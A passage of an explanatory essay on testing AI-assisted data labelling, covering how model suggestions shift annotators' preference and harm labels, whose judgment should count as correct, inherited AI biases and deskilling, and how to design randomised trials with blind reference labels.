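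The increase in speed is less certain. Analysts read fastest with the warning, but when Akter and colleagues compared how long each plan took in the first stage, neither form of assistance saved a statistically significant amount of time. Choi and colleagues' result may depend on the documents or on the four people who read them.

No topic became significantly more or less common with suggestions, but the study was too small to show that their frequencies stayed the same. The apparent difference from the New York conversations therefore offers little reassurance. The estimated share for academic goals, the most common topic, was five percentage points lower with plain suggestions than without them, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

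The first stage suggests that the larger risk may lie in choosing the categories. The two analysts who worked unaided listed 15 topics, while the two who had seen the AI's list of eight also listed eight. After discussion, all six analysts settled on 13, five of which were missing from the AI's list, including attendance and classroom environment. With only two people in each group, the difference could come from the individuals rather than the AI's list. But if every analyst had started from that list, they might not have noticed the missing topics, and checking the labels later would not have revealed them.

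### Scoring the same decisions against a second reference

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once unaided and once with an AI. The AI was trained on labels from a public image repository, and the researchers chose the images so that its answers matched those labels on exactly 70% of them. They then scored the students' decisions a second time, against the judgments of a radiologist and two trainees who had seen neither the repository's labels nor the AI's. Nobody has yet done a comparable study of the New York conversations.

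| Reference labels | Images | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Whether the students and the AI passed the complementarity test depended on which expert labels were used to score the same decisions. By the repository's labels, the AI made the students significantly more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone, so the team failed. By the panel's labels, the students with the AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and the unaided students, so the team passed.

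The pass is weak evidence of complementarity, because the improvement over unaided students was not significant in the main analysis. The second row also leaves out 23 images that the panel judged too uncertain to call. Of the remaining 27 images, 21 showed the disease, so a student who answered "yes" every time would have scored 77.8%, the same as the AI.

The AI had seemed most useful on those 23 uncertain images. Judged by the repository's labels, students changed 116 wrong decisions on them to right ones after seeing the AI's answer, and 26 right ones to wrong ones. The students were moving towards the repository's labels on images that the panel could not classify. When Baltay and colleagues put the uncertain images back and counted them all as healthy, or all as diseased, the AI's help made no significant difference to accuracy.

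The panel's labels are not ground truth either. Its three members agreed only slightly on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18) and tended to see more disease than the repository's readers had. Baltay and colleagues therefore say only that the AI's benefit depended on which experts' labels they used, not that the panel corrected the repository. A third reference for conversation themes would have the same problem, and for preferences it is even harder to say whose judgment should count as correct.

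## What makes a preference label right

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to visit a dying father who was cruel to them as a child. One answer urges them to go, because they may regret staying away. The other says they don't owe him a visit and helps them think about what they want. An annotator has to pick the better answer, and the screen shows that a model rated the second one higher. The annotator, who would have picked the first answer without help, picks the second. Whether the model made this label better or worse depends on what the label is for.

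### Three roles for an annotator

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the second, they give the designers evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority to decide on behalf of a population how the system should behave.

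Coyne does not discuss annotators who see a model's suggestions. The middle column of the table follows Coyne's account, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Role | What the annotator does | What the complementarity test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Chooses as the designers would | The designers' considered verdicts, given without seeing the model's preference |
| Evidence about a fact | Says what is true | Independent evidence of the fact |
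| Evidence about a community | Represents or estimates the community's views | The unaided views of a representative sample |
| Authority | Decides on the community's behalf | No accuracy score would settle the matter |

The test is easiest to run under extension. Coyne cites InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their judgments as a soft cutoff for choosing annotators. If the designers of the chatbot in the example don't want it to push users towards a decision, the second answer is the right choice, whatever the annotator thinks about the father. A model trained on the designers' past decisions might predict their wishes better than a new annotator, so its suggestion could well improve the label.

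If the annotator gives evidence about a fact, the developer needs other evidence of the same fact to check the label. Research on bereavement could show whether people often regret staying away, but nobody has a reference answer for what a person owes a cruel parent. Coyne argues that the evidence role does not suit questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about and that no independent standard settles. The extension or authority role may suit them instead.

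One comparison can also involve several kinds of question. Coyne recommends labelling qualities such as factual accuracy and style separately, with a suitable role for each. When the instructions ask only which answer is better, some annotators may try to follow company policy while others give their own opinion, and the dataset then mixes the two.

Annotators can give evidence about a community either by being a representative sample of it or by estimating what other people think. A model's suggestion affects these two tasks differently. Suppose that a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, and that a share $s$ of those people switch when they see that the model prefers the second. If nobody switches the other way, the share of labels that favour the first answer is

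$$(1-s)\,p$$

With $p$ at 60% and $s$ at 20%, this gives 48%, so the majority changes. Hiring more annotators would reduce random error but not this error. But someone estimating other people's views could reasonably consult a model that estimates them well.

### Annotators who decide on behalf of others

Coyne compares annotators who have authority to a small legislature. The designers have a reason to follow their choices because the annotators represent the population, not because they are likely to be right. A lone annotator doesn't have this authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its choices, which they seldom do explicitly.

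Coyne advises against checking such a group's labels against the designers' own, or treating agreement among its members as a sign of quality, because the group sets the standard. The reference label $y_i$ in the complementarity test is therefore undefined until the group decides. Using the group's unaided choices as the reference would not help, because no assisted group could then pass the test.

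According to Coyne, authority requires independence, and designers undermine that independence when they select annotators for agreement, train them on worked examples or overrule them. A recommendation from the developer's own model could also undermine it, though Coyne does not draw this conclusion. The developer would be influencing a decision it claimed to have handed over. This could wrong the people the annotators represent even if most observers thought the new labels were better, just as filling in someone else's ballot wrongs the voter even if the better candidate gets the vote.

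Advising people is different from filling in their ballots, and legislators take advice all the time. Coyne also discusses the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because they tend to be correct and because the jurors are chosen at random. Jurors normally hear both sides and deliberate without either side's lawyer present. By the same reasoning, giving the group arguments for both chatbot answers would interfere less with its independence than giving it a single recommendation from the company whose product is under review.

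### Whether people are right about preferences by definition

Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed to oversee AI even if AI raters become better than humans at most tasks. An answer about what people prefer is correct if it matches their preferences, so humans are by definition more accurate on such questions. AI may learn to predict those preferences well, but human values change, and Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

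This is a good argument about where the standard comes from, but it does not show that any particular annotator's label is more accurate than an AI's, especially if the label is meant to represent a whole community. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. About 40 people rated each of 555 situations from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Three later models each did better than at least 96% of participants.

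The crowd's average was the correct answer by definition, but no individual in the crowd came as close to it as the model did. The comparison favours the AI, since people gave their own ratings while the models were asked to predict the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared norm. That is more plausible for reading in church than for visiting a cruel father, where someone may hold a view while knowing that most people disagree. GPT-4.5 also made some large errors, such as estimating 2.7 for reading in church when people's average rating was 6.4. The researchers could discover these errors only by asking people, which supports Jain and colleagues' practical conclusion.

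A single answer can also be a poor guide to a person's own preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

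If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that predicted that answer 85% of the time would identify it more reliably than asking them once. The usual answer could therefore serve as a reference label. Unaided annotators sometimes depart from it, so a human-AI team could in principle pass the test.

This assumes a person's usual answer is the right one. Keswani and colleagues point out that a later answer may be better if the person has thought more about the question, or worse if they are tired. Some of their participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' answers varied more randomly. The researchers conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to why people change their minds.

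### Annotators without a settled preference

Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but has to answer. A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood scale. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may be more or less firm.

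PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers, contains 44 cases where the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to an answer that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

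Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose the cases because they were inconsistent, so these numbers don't show how common each type is. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or a task such as writing a story, they classified 13 as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. The question about the father probably belongs with the constructed preferences, since most annotators have values that bear on it but no ready answer.

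Ghafouri and colleagues also studied *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Not every pair is clearly equivalent, though. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its counterpart leaves out that phrase and asks for detailed steps. Someone could reasonably rate the second as more harmful.

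Their most striking result is that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They measured each person's consistency within a theme, such as privacy, with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random}}$$

Annotators with a low ratio count as consistent. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether a majority rated it above 50. An appendix reports that the result flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The more consistent half also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, so the choice of whom to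 exclude affects the labels.

The ratio does not show which half of the annotators was right. A privacy theme could include a question about where a bank's chief executive went to college and another about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils. An annotator who rates the first at 5 and the second at 80 has made a sensible distinction but gets a higher ratio for it. The appendix also reports no comparison with dropping a random half of the annotators, which might have flipped some close cases too. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering would produce better reward models.

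The same dataset also contains evidence that people really do differ. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individuals were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. This would be surprising if the ratings were mostly noise, although part of the gain may come from some people using higher numbers than others. The annotators were all based in the United States and rated prompts rather than choosing between answers, so the 18.6% cannot be applied directly to preference labelling.

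These findings weaken the claim that people are right by definition, because a label can be right in that sense only if the annotator has a preference to express. They also complicate the case against assistance, because an annotator who forms a preference on the spot may be influenced by the wording of the question or the order of the answers even without assistance. A developer can vary the wording and order so that their effects partly cancel out across annotators, but a visible model preference pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

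### Help with a judgment or a substitute for it

The annotator who switched to the second answer may have made a better judgment. Perhaps the model's preference led the annotator to notice the user's need to decide for themselves and, after some thought, to agree that this matters most. A first reaction is not automatically someone's real view. But the annotator may instead have assumed that the model knew best and stopped thinking. Both explanations lead to the same label, and both would produce the kind of shift towards the model's labels that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

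Under an alternative standard, reflective endorsement, a label is right if the annotator would stand by it after considering the main arguments on each side. Either the unaided or the assisted label can then be wrong, so the test can compare their accuracy.

Asking annotators whether they agree with their labels is not enough to show that the labels are right. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. For four of the 20 comparisons, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to point out 91% of the swaps, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring an answer they had rejected. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

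Some participants may have noticed the swaps without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of them. Participants may also have cared little about many of the comparisons. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people detected between a third and a half of the swaps. Annotators might defend their views about the father more firmly than those about a trivia answer, but a written justification is still weak evidence of a considered judgment.

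Repeated unaided judgments would provide a better baseline. If annotators change 15% of their choices when they see the same comparisons again without AI, a developer who finds a 15% change after showing them AI suggestions should check its direction before attributing it to the AI. Random changes should go both ways, while deference should move choices towards the AI's suggestions.

A developer could also find two models that disagree about the answers and randomly assign annotators to see one model's preference or the other's. The influence of the advice is then

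$$P(\text{first answer}\mid\text{advised first})-P(\text{first answer}\mid\text{advised second})$$

Suppose two groups see different recommendations, and 70% of one group and 40% of the other choose the first answer. Both groups then read the best case for each answer, without any recommendation, and choose again with the two answers side by side. A third group, which never saw a recommendation, does the same. If about 60% of every group now choose the first answer, the earlier gap came from the recommendations, and the final choices are a reasonable reference. If the gap remains, the recommendations are probably still affecting people's judgment. Repeating the question later in different words, without arguments or recommendations, would show whether the final choices last.

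These checks matter most for close comparisons. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set and measured how often the resulting reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels. For the smaller of two models, the disagreement rate was 40% when the reversed labels came from the closest comparisons and 23% when they came from the clearest ones. Annotators are also likely to have the weakest preferences of their own on close comparisons.

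Reflective endorsement has problems too. People who are shown both sides may not weigh them, and Jain and colleagues suspected that many raters in their fact-checking study had ignored the two-sided debate. Whoever writes the arguments can also make one side more persuasive. Two careful annotators may read the same arguments about the dying father and stand by different answers. Both labels then meet the standard, but the developer still has to decide which answer the chatbot should give.

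## Human judgment after AI help is withdrawn

Months of reading an AI's labels may change how an annotator judges items, even those labelled without its help. The annotator could have picked up a mistake that the AI keeps making, lost skill by leaving the work to the AI, or learned from an AI that is usually right. Researchers have reported some evidence of each effect, but mostly in tasks other than labelling, and often from tests within minutes of the AI's last answer.

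### Repeating the AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue samples by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice for every kind of sample except one, a 40/60 split of dark and light cells, which it always got wrong.

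In one experiment, 100 people judged 60 samples with this advice and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. In the next experiment, two groups of about 100 people each judged 40 samples with the advice and 40 without it. One group had the advice first, and the other had it second. The table shows how often they made mistakes on the 40/60 samples.

| Experiment | Order of work | First part | Second part |
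|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Earlier | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Later | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Later | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had never seen the AI's advice found these samples easy. After the advice disappeared, those who had seen it made three to five times as many mistakes on these samples as people who had never seen it, but almost none on other kinds of sample.

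Vicente and Matute also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never given advice. In the later experiment, people who had started with the AI classified 74% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 53% for people who had started alone. This suggests that some had learned a wrong rule, rather than simply needing time to start looking carefully again. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, so noticing that an AI makes mistakes does not reliably protect people from copying them.

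The second part followed straight after the first, so the experiments do not support the paper's claim that the influence is long-term. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up, reports that a warning reduces the effect. It also describes a group of clinicians who changed how they made decisions in real clinical work after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The researchers who reported this change thought the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

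Copied errors matter for complementarity because they occur on the items where people are most useful. The AI was wrong on all the 40/60 samples, so every sample that an unaided person got right was in the complementarity region. In the earlier experiment, people who had always worked alone got 95% of these samples right, while people who had used the AI got 82% right.

An ordinary complementarity test would have rejected this AI. The error rates over the 60 samples in the first part imply that unaided people were about 99% accurate, assisted people 94% and the AI 83%. An AI that was more accurate than people overall but consistently got one kind of item wrong would be more dangerous, because gains on other items could hide the errors that people were learning from it.

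### A bias that passes from labels to a model and back

The researchers in that experiment invented the AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead started with a bias in people's own labels. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers then chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

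The bias grew because the labels were noisy. The classifier reproduced a bias of three percentage points when the researchers trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched to "more sad", but it classified every set as "more sad" when they trained it on random labels with the same small bias. If the labels contain little else to learn from, a model can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer.

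Fifty new participants then judged 150 sets alone and 300 with the classifier. When working with the classifier, they answered first, saw its answer and could then change their own. In their first answers, people chose "more sad" for 49.9% of the sets when working alone and for 56.3% when working with the classifier, rising to 61.4% in the last block. In a comparison group that saw other people's answers instead, the share changed little, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

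In a labelling trial, collecting the annotator's answer before showing the AI's does not guarantee an independent answer, because the AI's suggestions for earlier items may have influenced it.

Glickman and Sharot never took the classifier away, so participants judged each new set only moments after seeing the classifier's answer to the previous one. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the bias lasts.

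The same process can improve people's judgment. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. When they worked with an algorithm, they gave each estimate before seeing its answer. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points before they worked with any algorithm, 13.5 with one that was always right, and 14.4 with one that made random errors, so practice alone probably does not explain the improvement with the accurate algorithm. However, that algorithm in effect gave people the correct answer after each estimate, and no labelling assistant is that reliable.

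Participants also worked with an algorithm that consistently overestimated. They thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one, although both had changed their estimates by about the same amount. Asking annotators whether a tool has changed their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Disuse could weaken a skill even if the AI makes no consistent error. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

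The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795). In the three months after, it was 22.4% (145 of 648) on colonoscopies done without the AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

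Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. But the study compared two periods and had no comparison group of similar clinics that had gone without AI. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patient. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment cannot rule out an effect of workload or of other differences between patients.

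The doctors also still had the AI on other days, so there was no time gap between using it and working without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, removed the AI completely. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The last group took place, on average, four to six months after those with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

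| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after the AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its performance before the AI was introduced. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI has gone. Their result does not rule out a lasting loss, since the margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall of about five points. They also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary improvement over the two years could have hidden some harm among the trainees.

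*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is a reasonable concern, but so far only one observational result supports it.

### Learning from an AI that is usually right

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study in which medical trainees were taught to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. After a lecture and a short workshop, each trainee classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. One group had an AI's help for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the rest, while a control group worked alone throughout. The AI outlined the suspicious area, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

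The trainees who had used the AI were 87.7% accurate on the last 15 scans, when nobody had help, compared with 77.8% for the control group. The researchers assigned trainees to groups at random and confirmed the diagnoses by surgery or three years of follow-up, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy figures. However, the retest came immediately, as in the experiments on copied errors.

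The AI also left these trainees with fewer shared errors, which matters when a team combines several labels by vote. Majority votes of three were 93.2% accurate among those who had used the AI and 82.1% accurate in the control group. In a separate experiment, trainees who saw the AI's output only during the workshop also became more accurate individually, but shared errors reduced the benefit of voting slightly more than among trainees who had no AI.

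Other experiments, however, found that people did worse after AI help was withdrawn. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 191 of 354 people were randomly given an AI that would solve fraction problems for them if they typed "answer?". When both groups then worked alone on identical problems, those who had used the AI did worse and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, although weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

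He and colleagues think the difference depends on whether people still have to work through the task. Their trainees could see the whole scan next to the AI's estimate, and the most accurate 3% won a prize. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem can skip the arithmetic, and the decline in the fractions study was greatest among people who had asked for complete solutions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a similar result from high-school mathematics, where unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores but a tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided the harm.

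If this explanation is right, a fact-checking tool that shows quotations should harm annotators' skills less than one that shows a verdict, because annotators still have to decide what the quotations imply. DeepMind's fact-checking study did not test this, since it measured raters' accuracy only while they had each kind of help.

### How a process can pass while its annotators get worse

A complementarity score measures final answers given with AI help. Annotators could get the same score whether they are learning from the AI or forgetting how to work without it. Good work with AI help also does not imply good work without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with an AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31 among 97 participants.

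Repeating the test later does not necessarily solve the problem, because the annotators' unaided performance may have changed too. In an invented example, a developer tests the same annotators in January and July, each time on 100 new sentences of equal difficulty. The annotators use the AI every day in between.

| | Annotators alone | AI alone | Annotators with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
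| January | 82 | 78 | 85 | Passes by 3 |
| July | 74 | 78 | 80 | Passes by 2 |

The process passes both times, but in July the annotators label fewer sentences correctly with the AI than they did in January without it. The AI even seems to have become more useful, because its benefit over unaided work has doubled from three sentences to six. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the unaided scores in the two periods and $T_2$ is the later score with AI, then

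$$T_2-H_2=(T_2-H_1)+(H_1-H_2)$$

The apparent benefit in July is $-2+8=6$. The annotators have lost eight correct sentences, and the AI gives them back six.

In the Polish clinics, the AI may have looked more helpful than it was because using it had weakened doctors' unaided work. After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 points. But the assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials could have the same problem, because a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate the benefit if their unaided work has weakened.

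A decline in the annotators' unaided accuracy is even easier to miss when the AI is more accurate than they are from the start. The team then has to beat the AI's score, which doesn't change even if the annotators' accuracy falls a long way.

Learning distorts the result in the opposite direction. If the annotators had learned enough from the AI to score 86 in July both with and without it, the process would fail the test, even though its labels were better than in January.

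### What is known about annotators

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to fact-checking work. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines shown with images were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average.

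On the new items that followed each discussion, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting change, because participants had not used the AI for two weeks. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points between the first and last sessions, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same work without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain the larger fall. The study found no sign that people had learned to spot fakes, but it does not show a lasting loss of skill.

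The evidence on copied errors probably applies best to paid annotators. The participants in the later tissue experiments were online workers who classified one item after another, much as annotators do, and they copied the error after only 40 to 60 items. But they judged simple images of an invented disease, without the guidelines and quality checks that annotators often have.

The colonoscopy results are harder to apply to new crowd workers, who may have little skill to lose compared with doctors who have decades of experience. The greater risk may be that they never develop the skill. Unaided fact-checkers at DeepMind seemed to improve with practice, but an annotator who accepts the AI's verdicts from the first day might not. A before-and-after comparison would miss this lost improvement because it would show no decline.

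Nobody has shown how annotators of subjective text label after AI suggestions are withdrawn. Schroeder and colleagues measured how far people's labels moved while the suggestions were on the screen, but not how they labelled afterwards. Annotators who have labelled hundreds of excerpts with GPT-4's suggestions may go on applying GPT-4's reading of the codebook when they work alone. If a developer then scored GPT-4 against their unaided labels, the score would again include agreement that GPT-4's suggestions had helped to produce.

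## How to test an AI-assisted labelling process

A labelling team can test its process with a randomised trial. One group of annotators labels a set of items with the AI's suggestions, another group labels the same items without them, and the AI labels every item alone. The team scores all three sets of labels against reference labels from people who saw no suggestions. This design is enough for the complementarity test and also allows a stricter comparison with no extra human work.

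### Combining labels by formula

Two imperfect sources of information are usually better than one, so assisted labels can be more accurate than both the annotators' own labels and the AI's, even if the interaction between annotators and AI adds nothing further. The test should therefore also include a baseline that combines the unaided human labels with the AI's labels by formula. If the assisted labels are no more accurate than this baseline, accuracy is not a reason to show annotators the AI's suggestions.

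For a yes-or-no label, a standard way to combine independent judgments is a weighted vote. A source that is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose three unaided annotators are each 75% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate. Each annotator's weight is 1.10 and the AI's is 1.73, so the formula follows the AI unless all three annotators disagree with it. If all the errors are independent, the result is right with probability

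$$0.85\,(1-0.25^3)+0.15\,(0.75)^3=0.90$$

The AI alone is 85% accurate, and the annotators' majority vote is 84% accurate. If three annotators worked with AI assistance and their majority vote was 88% accurate, they would pass the complementarity test but still do worse than the formula.

With only one annotator, the formula always follows either the annotator or the AI, whichever is more accurate, so it does no better than that one alone. Improving on this requires information that varies from item to item, such as the AI's confidence. In practice, real errors are not independent, so the team would estimate the weights with a statistical model, using items that it leaves out of the final comparison.

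*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar comparison from a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.7% when GPT-4o judged only the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest without its help. When those people also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, accuracy was 74.9%, but the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance.

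### Assigning annotators and items

A trial can randomise the items, the annotators or both. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised cases. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail at 948 randomly chosen hearings and none at 943 others. The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers knew what the algorithm would have recommended at every hearing, so they could also assess it alone without letting it decide any cases.

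Randomising only which items come with AI suggestions is riskier in labelling, because annotators who see suggestions on some items may apply the AI's way of judging to the others, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments with faces. The supposedly unaided labels would then move towards the AI's, and the trial would understate the AI's influence. It is safer to sort annotators by experience, randomly assign them to a group with suggestions or a group without, and give both groups the same items in random order. Both groups should work during the same weeks, because raters may improve between rounds, as they did in DeepMind's fact-checking study.

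Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) used several of these safeguards in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*. Five medical experts marked the steps of reasoning in students' diagnoses. Three of them, chosen at random, received a model's suggestions, and the other two received none. All five had labelled earlier texts without suggestions, so the researchers could check whether the groups already differed. They also mixed 50 texts the experts had already labelled into 100 new ones to see how consistently each expert labelled the same text. The experts with suggestions were about as consistent as the others.

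With two people in a group, the trial couldn't separate the effect of suggestions from one person's habits. In one phase, an expert in the control group labelled one category very differently from the other experts. Including that phase lowers the control group's average agreement from 0.63 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Collecting the reference labels

The people who supply the reference labels should not see the AI's suggestions or know which group produced a label. Otherwise the reference labels may shift toward the AI's judgments, as the assisted labels did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

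Careful reference labels are expensive, but to compare sets of labels, the team needs them only for items on which at least two sets disagree. If the assisted label and the AI's label are the same, both are right or both are wrong, so the item can't affect the difference between their scores. The team should also get reference labels for a random sample of the other items, to estimate each set's overall accuracy and to keep the reference labellers from assuming that every item is disputed.

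Checking only the labels that annotators changed would catch suggestions they wrongly rejected but miss errors that suggestions led them to accept. Those errors appear only in comparison with the unaided group.

The references will contain mistakes too. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 random statements from their database, disagreed with the official label on three, and found three more that the evidence could not settle. If 6% of yes-or-no references are wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with who labelled the item, a true gain of 2 percentage points will look like

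$$(1-2\times 0.06)\times 2=1.76$$

Errors in the reference labels matter more as the AI improves. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the official label, they attributed 12 of the disagreements to an incorrect or ambiguous label. A team that uses a strong AI rater should have a second blind labeller check the disputed reference labels, because otherwise the test may mostly measure errors in those labels.

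### Wrong suggestions and unaided retests

An AI that is 95% accurate makes only about five errors in 100 items, too few to show whether annotators can catch them. The team can add suggestions that it knows to be wrong. With about 100 of these, each shown to one annotator, the team could estimate to within about ten percentage points how often annotators accept a wrong suggestion.

The errors should resemble the AI's own, because people catch a garbled number more easily than a misapplied definition. A weaker version of the same model can provide realistic mistakes. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes an experiment in which one group worked without assistance, one with suggestions from a minimally trained model, and one with suggestions from a better-trained model. This design also shows how the benefit of assistance changes with the AI's accuracy.

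Planted errors make the AI less reliable than in real use, and annotators who notice may become more sceptical of all its suggestions. The team should keep planted errors to a small share of the items, leave them out of the accuracy comparison, and correct them before the labels enter a dataset. It could also give some assisted annotators no planted errors and check whether they treat ordinary suggestions differently from the other assisted annotators.

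Some annotators from each group should label fresh items unaided before the trial, soon after it and again some weeks later. Comparing how the two groups change over time separates the lasting effects of suggestions, good or bad, from the effects of practice.

### Why individual accuracy can mislead

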